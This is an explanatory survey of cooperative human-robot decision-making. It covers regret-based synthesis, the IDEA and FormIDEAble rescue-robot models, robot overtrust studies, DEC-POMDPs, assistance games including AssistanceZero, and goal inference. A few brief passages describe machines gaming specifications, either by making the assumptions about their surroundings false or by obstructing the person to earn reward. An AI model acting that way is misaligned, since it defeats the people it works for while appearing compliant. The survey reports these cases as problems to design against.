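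If the algorithm treats the person as hostile, it compares the worst cases, 7 and 5, and builds on the far side. The robot then finishes the arch no matter what anyone does, but it never gives the person a chance to help. Muvvala and colleagues call the result "unfriendly".

If the algorithm assumes the person will help, it builds on the near side, which should use 1 unit. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains that when an algorithm assumes full cooperation, it in effect designs both partners, so its guarantee holds only if the machine's actual partner behaves exactly as designed. That can work when both partners are software, but a person can't be programmed to follow the designed strategy.

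The remaining option is to model the person's behavior as random with known probabilities, which gives a Markov decision process. If the person interferes with probability p, building on the near side takes 1 + 6p units on average, which is less than 5 whenever p is below two thirds. But p is hard to know. Muvvala and colleagues also object that this model treats people's actions as chance events, when people choose their actions to pursue their own aims.

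### Leaving the other side able to do its part

A machine can also meet its specification by making the assumption about its surroundings false, like the robot that holds an object just out of reach. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, give the example of a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It must keep the total force smooth if the pilot's inputs are well behaved. But the pilot reacts to the forces, so the stabiliser could provoke erratic inputs and would then no longer have to keep the total force smooth.

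Ordinary synthesis requires only that the guarantees hold if the assumptions hold. Bloem and colleagues add requirements about what must remain possible. For example, at every moment it must still be possible for the assumptions to hold. A robot that keeps the object permanently out of reach violates this requirement, because the person can then never grip it.

Their main illustration is a computer supplier. Whenever a customer's computer breaks, the supplier must eventually deliver a new one, or get the old one working and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic blockages on the way to the customer eventually clear, and that a technician who can get through will eventually fix the machine. The supplier is also able to block the road itself. Bloem and colleagues compare five ways of behaving:

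1. Block the road and do nothing. This satisfies the contract, because the assumption about traffic is now false.
2. Block the road but keep delivering printing supplies. The customer may still be satisfied if the computer recovers by itself.
3. Leave the road clear and send a technician with supplies. The supplier depends on the assumptions but leaves them able to come true.
4. Deliver new computers and block the road anyway. The customer is satisfied, whatever happens to the traffic.
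5. Deliver new computers and leave the road clear.

The fifth is the best and the first is the worst. The third and fourth have no fixed order, since one favours the assumptions and the other the guarantees. The combinations give a hierarchy of 14 levels of cooperation. The algorithm finds the highest level the machine can reach, and the machine moves up during operation if its surroundings make that possible. In the worst case, the computing time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the specification, as it does for ordinary synthesis from temporal logic.

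"Still possible" is a weak condition when the other party is a person. A robot that whispers a request for help meets it, because somebody might hear. Bloem and colleagues deliberately leave out probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to invent them. They also don't assume that the other party has goals.

### Minimising regret

Muvvala and colleagues avoid both pessimism and made-up probabilities in a different way. They define the regret of a choice as how much worse it turned out than the best choice would have, given what the person did. The table gives the regrets for the arch.

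| Where the robot builds | Person interferes | Person leaves it alone | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near side | 7 − 5 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |
| Far side | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 |

The robot builds on the near side because that option has the lower maximum regret. It must also finish the task within an energy budget, whatever the person does. A budget of 7 is enough for the near side, but a budget of 6 would not be.

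The strategy can depend on what the person has done so far, which makes the robot's behaviour more interesting in longer tasks. The team ran such strategies on a real robot arm. In one demonstration, the arm began building an arch on the near side, a person took away one of the supports, and the arm moved to the far side and finished there. It used 6 of the 10 units it was allowed, while going to the far side at once would have used 4. In another, the arm had to line up three blocks. The person first got in the way, so the arm worked on the far side. The person then moved a block, which made the near side attractive again, and the arm went back and finished there.

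Keeping track of this history takes a lot of time and memory. For the arch, raising the budget from 10 to 18 increased the computing time from 405 to 898 seconds and the memory from 6 to 22 gigabytes. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks*, made the method up to ten times faster and handled up to twice as many objects and locations.

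Regret does not depend on how likely each case is. If people interfered nine times in ten, the near side would take 6.4 units on average and the far side 5, but a robot following the rule would still choose the near side. Such an optimistic choice wastes a little electricity with toy blocks, but it is harder to accept when the robot is looking for help for somebody who is hurt.

### A fallen person and a bystander

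Suppose a search-and-rescue robot is exploring a building after an explosion. It finds someone who has fallen and can't move, and it is too small to carry them. It can ask a nearby survivor to help, or it can call a first responder, such as a firefighter or paramedic. There are few first responders, and they are busy. The survivor may agree or may head for the exit.

Most survivors of a disaster help others, although popular accounts feature panic and selfishness. Researchers call survivors who help before or alongside the professionals zero responders. The social identity approach in psychology offers an explanation for their behaviour. Besides a personal identity, each person has several social identities that come from the groups they belong to, such as a profession, a family or a football club. The situation determines which identity affects their behaviour. For example, someone who acts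 as a software engineer at a conference acts as one of the neighbours during a flood at home. People tend to treat each other better while they see each other as members of the same group.

In an emergency, shared danger can create such a group. Strangers in the same station come to share an identity and form what psychologists call a psychological crowd, whose members help each other and expect help. A minority don't come to share this identity, and they look after themselves. *Modelling social identification and helping in evacuation simulation* (2016) built a simple version of this into a crowd model, in which simulated pedestrians who share the identity may help others and the rest head straight for safety.

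Abeywickrama and colleagues asked how anyone could turn social identity, a psychological state, into something that software can use. Gavidia-Calderon, Kordoni and colleagues (2024), in *The IDEA of Us*, give one answer. Their software architecture, IDEA, works in four steps:

1. The robot notices a fallen person with a survivor nearby, and collects signs of the survivor's identity, such as what they say.
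2. A classifier estimates the probability that the survivor shares an identity with the fallen person.
3. The software builds a small game in which the robot either asks the survivor or calls a first responder, and the survivor then reacts.
4. It computes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone, and the robot carries out its half.

In the worked example, a survivor who follows the robot out gets 1 point for a safe evacuation. They gain another 0.3 for acting as their identity would lead one to expect, and lose 0.3 for acting against it. A survivor who shares the identity therefore gets 1.3 for bringing the fallen person along and 0.7 for leaving them, while one who doesn't gets 0.7 for bringing them and 1.3 for leaving them. The game's prediction depends only on the survivor's identity, so it can be no better than the probability from step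 2.

Earlier work by the same team had estimated that probability from speech, because people who say "we" are more likely to feel part of a group than people who say "I". They trained a language model on what survivors said in videos, and it had a Brier score of 0.12. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The simulated people in their evaluation don't speak, so IDEA used the age, gender and cultural background of both the survivor and the fallen person instead, and the score was 0.25. Forecasting 50% every time also scores exactly 0.25. If everyone's real chance of helping were close to one half, even a forecaster who knew those chances would score close to 0.25, so the classifier may not have been badly trained. Either way, these three characteristics gave the robot very little information about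 who would help.

The evaluation extended IMPACT, a simulation of people leaving a transport hub, which other researchers had validated against evacuation drills. The simulation had 800 survivors, eight first responders and two exits. To represent the disaster's severity, the team varied how long a fallen person needs to recover without help, from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. With a recovery time of 6 minutes, IDEA reduced the median evacuation time from 308 to 266 seconds, or 13.6%, and did significantly better than a robot that always asked, one that always called a first responder, and no robot at all. Over the 20 recovery times tested, the reduction compared with no robot ranged from about 1% to 15%. IDEA had or tied for the lowest median at 13 of these recovery times, and the robot that always called a first responder did so at 7.

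The paper's conclusion that IDEA helps most in disasters of medium severity depends on a doubtful measure of severity. Without a robot, the median evacuation time stayed between 301.5 and 320 seconds whether fallen people needed half a minute or ten minutes, so the severity setting hardly changed the outcome.

### Adding a safety requirement

IDEA picks the action with the best predicted payoff, but gives no assurance that help will arrive in time. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) adds such an assurance. All five of IDEA's creators worked on it with Lestingi, who had modelled the tired patient in the corridor, and two others.

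The designer models each decision as a priced timed Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process with clocks and costs that accumulate. The robot controls some of the transitions, while others happen by chance and represent people's behaviour. The designer builds the model from four templates, which cover a choice by the robot, an action that takes time, a hidden choice by a person (such as whether they have come to share an identity), and a visible choice by a person (such as whether they agree to help).

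The software then looks for a strategy that will

minimise E(cost) subject to P(F (goal ∧ cost ≤ B)) ≥ p

Here E is the average and F again means "eventually". The goal might be that the fallen person has help, B is a limit such as a maximum time, and p is the required probability of reaching the goal within that limit. The cost can be time or the use of scarce first responders. The robot must reject any strategy that breaks the condition, even one with an excellent average.

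Suppose, with invented numbers, that a willing bystander gets the fallen person help in 2 minutes and a first responder takes 5. If the bystander refuses, the robot has lost a minute and must then call the responder, which makes 6. The bystander agrees with probability 0.7. Asking takes

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2 minutes

on average, which is much better than 5. Now suppose that the safety requirement is help within 5 minutes with a probability of at least 90%. Asking meets the time limit only when the bystander agrees, which is 70% of the time, so it fails. The robot must call the responder and accept an average that is 1.8 minutes longer.

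The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the limit were 6 minutes, asking would always meet it. If the bystander's probability of agreeing were 0.9, asking would just meet the requirement, with an average of 2.4 minutes. The definition also allows a strategy to choose at random. A robot that asked one time in three and otherwise called would meet the limit with probability ⅓ × 0.7 + ⅔ × 1 = 0.9, and its average would be 4.4 minutes. In practice, though, FormIDEAble carries out the most probable action, so it would call every time. Always calling seems better, because the random strategy reaches 90% only as an average over many rescues. Whenever the robot happened to ask, the fallen person would have only a 70% chance of timely help.

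The rules from the block-building example lead to different choices here. If the algorithm treats the bystander as hostile, the robot calls the responder, because the worst case is then 5 minutes rather than 6. If the algorithm minimises regret, the robot asks the bystander, because the largest regret is 1 minute for asking and 3 for calling. With this second rule, the robot would call only if the designer also set a hard limit of 5 minutes.

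FormIDEAble's guarantee also depends on the estimated probability that people will comply. If the classifier estimates 0.92 when the true probability is 0.6, the robot asks, and 40% of the people it finds wait 6 minutes. Lestingi and colleagues leave the effect of such errors on the guarantee to future work.

### What 4,000 simulated evacuations showed

Lestingi and colleagues evaluated FormIDEAble in simulation, with no real participants. They ran 4,000 simulations with the extended version of IMPACT to compare FormIDEAble with IDEA, with no robot, and with robots that always called or always asked. One scenario varied the crowd from 150 to 700 people and the number of first responders from 1 to 30. The other had only 9 first responders for 800 people.

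The table shows the size of the difference between FormIDEAble and each alternative, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen run under one policy has a higher value than a run under the other. By the usual convention, the difference counts as negligible if that chance is between 44% and 56%.

| Compared with | Evacuation time, varied | Evacuation time, scarce | Responder calls, varied | Responder calls, scarce |
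|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | small | large | not compared | not compared |
| Always call | negligible | negligible | negligible | medium |
| Always ask | negligible | medium | not compared | not compared |
| IDEA | negligible | small | negligible | medium |

Most of these differences are statistically significant, including several negligible ones, because with so many runs the tests can detect even tiny differences. The exceptions are the two comparisons of evacuation time with a robot that always calls. In the varied scenario, the robot's choice of policy hardly mattered. When responders were scarce, FormIDEAble evacuated people about as fast as always calling did, but with fewer calls, which is an advantage if the responders have other urgent work.

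The team also tested how well FormIDEAble could predict whether help would arrive within a time bound. Precision is the share of its "yes" predictions that came true, and recall is the share of timely rescues that it had predicted. With the tighter bound, precision was 93.2% and recall was 94.0% in the varied scenario, and they were 96.7% and 96.9% in the scarce one. With a bound twice as long, precision was at least 99% and recall was 100%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often help arrived in time. If it arrived in time in 99% of cases, a program that always predicted "yes" would have a precision of 99% and a recall of 100%.

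Further tests inside the synthesis tool compared FormIDEAble with random choice. In one test, a single survivor could help only one of two fallen people, one of them a child. When the goal was just to complete a rescue, the strategy was faster than random choice but did not consistently make the child's rescue more likely. When the designer made the child's priority part of the goal, the child's rescue became substantially more likely and the rescue took slightly longer.

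In the other test, with five survivors and five fallen people, FormIDEAble made fewer calls to responders than random choice did. The two methods had comparable chances of finishing within the time limit, and both chances fell as the limit became stricter.

Computing a strategy is fast enough for a robot to do when it finds someone on the floor. On an Apple M3 processor, it took less than 0.15 seconds on average for a decision about one person, less than 0.5 seconds for up to two, and about 2.25 seconds for the largest cases.

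FormIDEAble learned to predict who helps from 100 runs of the simulation. The main weakness is that the team then tested it on the same simulation, so high accuracy shows that the decision model matches the simulated crowd. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that people in real emergencies may behave differently, and plan to base the probabilities on real data.

### When people comply too readily

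In FormIDEAble, the risk is that people refuse to comply. Experiments with rescue robots suggest that people may also be too willing to follow a robot's directions.

Robinette, Li and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in 2016. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When each volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards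 an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

According to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 participants in one set of runs followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. They had some reason to, since the robot pointed to an exit and there was smoke in the way they had come. In other runs, the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. People began to question it, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture, which is harder to excuse. Most of the 42 volunteers across all the runs were students, so the exact rates may not carry over to other people.

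*The Development of Overtrust* notes that the same researchers' earlier studies in virtual environments had given the opposite result, with people not following a faulty robot. It suggests that a feeling of real danger may increase trust, or that people in danger hand over responsibility to the machine. Compliance estimated from simulations or calm drills may therefore not match compliance in a real emergency. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* adds that people might wait for a robot before starting to leave, or might crowd round it and block its way. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) still treats whether evacuees will follow a guide robot as a question to investigate.

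Following a robot to an exit is different from stopping to help a stranger at its request, so we can't use these experiments to find a better value than 0.7. They do expose a gap in the model, which doesn't measure harm to the people the robot asks. The more readily people comply, the more easily asking passes the safety requirement. At 95% compliance, asking would take 2.2 minutes on average and the robot would ask almost everyone. If the robot had misjudged the route, it would be sending bystanders into smoke, and neither the waiting time nor the number of responder calls would reflect the harm to them. The simulation also leaves out the risk that an untrained person will make an injury worse by moving the victim. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that help in the simulation can only speed up recovery.

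A designer could add a requirement to protect the bystander, for instance

G (ask ⇒ route_checked)

so that the robot asks for help only when it has recently checked the way. Such a rule constrains the robot and holds however trusting the bystander is.

### Predicting help from age, gender and culture

The idea of a rescue robot choosing whom to ask for help based on age, gender and apparent culture is uncomfortable. In the simulation, these characteristics determine the probability that someone helps. For example, a man helps an elderly woman from the same cultural cluster (a group of countries with similar cultures) 40% of the time. A real robot would have to guess these characteristics from people's appearance through smoke.

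The theory behind IDEA gives little support to this use of demographic cues. It holds that shared danger can override people's differences and make them one group. If so, the categories they belonged to beforehand should predict poorly who will help, and what they say or do during the emergency should predict it better. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues reply that stable characteristics can complement speech, and cite research in which some groups, such as children, are more likely to receive help. They used only stable characteristics in the simulation because the simulated people can't talk.

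Even an accurate statistical pattern may be a bad basis for a rule. *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation* found that people in a virtual library fire tended to follow the crowd, and were more likely to follow men. It recommends that staff training reinforce men's leading role in directing evacuations. Training all staff and giving them clearly visible uniforms would be an equally good response, because it would help people follow whoever knows the way out.

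A safety threshold can also turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in treatment. Suppose, with the invented times above, that the classifier predicts that bystanders will help fallen people from one group with probability 0.92 and those from another with probability 0.85. The requirement is still 90% within 5 minutes. The robot therefore asks a bystander to help people in the first group, who wait 2.32 minutes on average. It must call a responder for people in the second group, who wait 5 minutes, more than twice as long, although asking a bystander would have taken 2.6 minutes on average.

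If fairness means equal average waits, the robot treats the second group worse, because that group waits longer on average. If it means equal chances of timely help, the robot treats the first group worse, because 8% of that group wait 6 minutes while everyone in the second is certain of help within 5. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that definitions of fairness can conflict so that no system satisfies them all.

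In this example the robot could avoid the problem by calling the responder at once, asking the bystander while the responder is on the way, and cancelling the call if the bystander agrees. A refusal then causes no delay. With 70% compliance, the average wait is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 minutes. Help always arrives within 5 minutes, which meets the time limit without any prediction about the bystander. However, some responders would set out unnecessarily, which matters when there are only nine for 800 people. None of the policies in the 4,000 runs included this option, but a designer could add it to FormIDEAble's model as a third action.

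## A building assistant: cooperating without knowing the other's goal

The rescue robot knew its goal and was unsure only whether bystanders would help. Many assistants have a willing partner but don't know what the partner is making. This also differs from working with someone whose goal is known but whose habits are not.

Suppose a person is building with toy bricks, and a robot that wants to help knows only that a wall and a tower are equally likely. With invented numbers, someone building a wall picks a red brick with probability 0.8, and someone building a tower picks one with probability 0.3. The person picks a red brick. By Bayes' rule,

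P(wall | red) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

If the next brick is red too, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 88%.

Suppose the robot loses 10 points for helping with the wrong building and 2 points for asking a question that settles the matter. After one red brick, a robot that starts on a wall is wrong 27% of the time and loses 2.7 points on average, so it should ask. After two red bricks, starting on a wall loses 1.2 points on average, so it should act. With these penalties, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure.

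The robot could also wait to see the next brick. After the first red brick, there is a 66% chance that the next one will be red, and acting then costs 1.2 on average. If it isn't red, the robot is close to undecided and should ask, which costs 2. Waiting therefore costs about 0.66 × 1.2 + 0.34 × 2 ≈ 1.5, plus the cost of the delay. Asking at once is better only if the delay costs more than about 0.5.

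### Partners who see different things

This calculation treats the person as a source of evidence, but the person is also choosing what to do, and may take the robot into account. The general model for partners who share a reward but have different information is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, define it for any number of partners. For two, it consists of

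- a set of states, S, and a starting state,
- a set of actions for each partner,
- the probability P(s′ | s, a¹, a²) that actions a¹ and a² lead from state s to state s′,
- a reward R(s, a¹, a²) that the partners share,
- a set of observations for each partner, and the probability O(o¹, o² | a¹, a², s′) that they observe o¹ and o², and
- a number of steps, T.

With a single agent, this model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If that agent also sees the true state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process, like the one for the handover.

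Each partner follows a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations that partner might have had. The problem is to find the pair of rules with the highest expected total reward, and there are a great many pairs. If each partner sees one of two things at every step and has two actions, there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 sequences over four steps. Each partner therefore has 2³⁰ rules, or about a billion, which makes about 10¹⁸ pairs. With a fifth step, each partner alone has more than 10¹⁸ rules.

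Bernstein and colleagues prove that no method avoids this growth in general. For two or more partners, and fewer steps than states, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, meaning it is as hard as any problem for which a computer could guess a solution and check it in exponential time. No algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Exact methods take only exponential time for a single agent with partial information, and only polynomial time for an ordinary Markov decision process.

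The proof uses a puzzle in which neighbouring tiles on a huge grid must match. Each partner sees the position of one randomly chosen square and has to name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has seen. They lose a point if their squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if they have the same square and name different tiles. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid. Planning for the pair is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

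According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is easier, though still NP-complete, when the partners' observations together reveal the state and neither partner affects what happens to the other or what the other sees. These conditions might hold for two robots exploring separate buildings, but not for a person and a robot adding bricks to the same building.

### One reward that only the person knows

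An assistance game is another special case, and it fits the brick example well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of each next state.
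- Θ is the set of possible goals, or more exactly of reward parameters θ.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which depends on θ.
- P₀ is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts by drawing the initial state and θ at random from P₀, a distribution both players know. Only the person sees θ, which in the brick example is either "wall" or "tower". At each turn, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both players share the same reward, but the robot can't use it as evidence about θ, because its rule for choosing actions may depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

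Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of rules reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. Each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a conditional instruction, such as "pick red if you want a wall and blue if you want a tower". The person can follow the instruction because they know θ. Since θ is the only private information and never changes, the coordinator needs to track only the state and the probability of each θ. The problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. In a general DEC-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to consider everything each partner might have seen so far.

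The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief. Even so, with five actions and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, conditional instructions to consider at every turn.

If the designer instead fixes a model of how the person acts for each θ, the person becomes part of the robot's environment. Finding the robot's best response then also means solving a POMDP, but one without the conditional instructions.

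### Why the person has reason to teach

Because the reward is shared, the person gains when the robot learns what they want. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that staples are probably worth much more, and will make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's own work by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's work by 4.1.

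Starting with two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Starting with one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.55). So the best demonstration isn't always what an expert would do alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated people showing a robot which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of values, the robot did better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after ones chosen to collect the most reward.

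*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which the best solution has the person wait at one point, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. Someone cooking alone would have no reason to wait.

As in SharedPlans, the partners communicate only because it helps, so a person who loses interest in the wall has no duty to tell the robot. A joint persistent goal would create that duty, but the robot doesn't know the person's goal, so the partners can at most mutually believe that both want whatever the person wants.

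### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a small version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns the pair a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

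The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts an assistant's behaviour by trial and error. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. It had to learn both to guess the house and to act on its guess from the same noisy reward, and early in training, the clearest signal was that placing blocks usually loses points.

One attempted fix was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. This helped a little, but the team warns that such an assistant would have an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. This problem is similar to that of the robot that holds an object just out of reach, and it shows why the person and the assistant must share a reward in an assistance game.

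AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rewards and what follows each move, but here these depend on the hidden house and on the person. AssistanceZero therefore predicts them:

1. From the history of the game, the network estimates which moves are promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs at each position in the finished house, and what the person will do next.
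2. The search tries a move, draws a response from the prediction about the person, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
3. After many such trials, looking further ahead along promising lines, the assistant chooses a move that the search has favoured.
4. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the actual house and what the person actually did.

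Training takes far more games than people could play, so the team needed simulated people. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions, and compared eight models of human builders. Two models trained to build as efficiently as possible were much too fast. They finished about 99% or more of a house in ten minutes, whereas real people finished 80%, and they predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, and the best finished only 41%. Combining imitation with planning worked best overall. It finished 75% of the house and predicted actions nearly as well as imitation alone. Assistants trained with the two efficient builders did worst when paired with the other models.

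The table shows results with simulated people on houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The team tested PPO with the imitation model, and tested two other kinds of assistant with the combined model. One predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other is the same predictor, trained further (fine-tuned) to imitate the experienced helper.

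| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Combined | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Combined | Predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Combined | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
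| Combined | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varied order. The researchers told them nothing about the helpers. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

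This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful helper for real people, even with an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence that other ways of training assistants are worse. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person for as long as needed. The team didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, because people would find it hard to judge a single move such as a step to the left.

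### Asking, and arranging to find out

The Minecraft assistant can move, build or do nothing, but it can't ask a question. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that can ask questions and has no fixed list of goals. The person says something vague, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts cooking. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done so far, scores them, and revises the list as the person continues.

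The robot measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs,

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of goal g. With n possible goals, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and then equals log n. The robot asks when H > C × log n, in other words when its uncertainty exceeds a fraction C of the maximum. C is high just after a question, so that the robot doesn't pester the person, and then falls steadily to a minimum. In the brick example, uncertainty is 85% of the maximum after one red brick and 54% after two. Any C between these values would make the robot ask after the first brick and act after the second.

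The team ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, which would take an average of 23 steps without mistakes. Robots that relied on language alone or on actions alone caused between 11 and 13 unnecessary steps. Combining the two reduced this to 4.9, even when the robot asked no questions. When it asked an average of about two questions per session, the number fell to 4.1 with a small language model and 3.1 with a large one. Most of the improvement came from combining language and actions. The figures for how early the robot identified the dish are harder to trust. With questions, its last wrong guess came on average within the first 7% of a session, yet its top guess was right at only 75% to 79% of steps. If both figures refer to the same guesses, they can't both be correct. The team tested the physical robot in only three trials, with members of the research group who were not involved in the work.

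The entropy rule doesn't account for how much a mistake would matter. A robot unsure which of two kinds of pasta to use has no need to ask while it is still fetching the pan. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a drone that fetches medicine for an injured person. Once the drone knows which object to fly to, it works out the best route for each combination of obstacles that might be passable, and asks about an obstacle only if the answer could change the route. In the paper's simulations, each interruption carries a penalty of 10, plus 1 for each obstacle asked about. Asking about two obstacles together therefore carries a penalty of 12, while asking about one carries a penalty of 11, plus another 11 if the answer doesn't settle the route. Separate questions are better only if the chance of needing the second is below 1 in 11.

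In 25 simulated scenarios, each run five times, the drone that asked selectively always succeeded, as did one that asked about everything. A drone that never asked succeeded in 71% of the simple scenarios and 40% of the complex ones. In a test with a real drone and three spoken commands, the selective version asked 1.3 questions on average, and the version that asked about everything asked 2.7. Both completed all three tasks, while the version that never asked completed one. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but the reduction in questions is consistent with the simulations.

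A robot can also act so that the person's next action reveals their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. To find one, the robot predicts the person's next action under each goal, adds up the differences between every pair of predictions, and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the person is making either a salad or a stew, and both need kale. The robot fetches all the remaining shared ingredients, which leaves the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. Fetching the ingredients helps the person, and the robot learns which dish they are making from where they put the kale, without having to ask.

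The team reports earlier and more accurate guesses than other methods produced, both in simulation and on real robots. They also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot tries to catch a person who has good reason to hide their plan. The method therefore works without the person's cooperation, so designers should be careful about calling it a form of communication.

### When the person changes their mind

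Suppose the person has picked five red bricks and then decides to build a tower after all. A robot that assumes a fixed goal is now more than 99% sure of the wall. It needs to see four bricks of other colours in a row before it considers a tower more likely. A robot that allows a 10% chance that the person changes their mind before each brick needs to see only two. However, it never becomes as sure of the wall, giving it a probability of 93% after the five red bricks.

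*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an assembly task. The person lines up pairs of parts at four places on a table, and a robot arm presses each pair together. Thirty times a second, the robot uses the position of the person's wrist to update its estimate of what they are doing, allowing each time for a 1% chance that their intention has changed. If the person's hand approaches the arm, the robot infers that they want to guide it by hand to repair a failed assembly, and moves to meet them. In one version, the robot also checks this inference, and goes back to work if the hand carries on towards the parts.

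Ten people tried four systems, up to six times each. The researchers added small random errors to the robot's pushes so that some assemblies would fail. The table gives averages per trial and trust ratings out of 5.

| System | Time | Failures left | Energy used by person | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works by itself, no repairs | 103 s | 1.84 | – | 2.6 |
| Person always guides robot | 64 s | 0 | 31.8 J | 3.4 |
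| Robot tracks intentions | 171 s | 0 | 13.4 J | 3.5 |
| Robot tracks intentions and checks | 167 s | 0 | 8.9 J | 4.0 |

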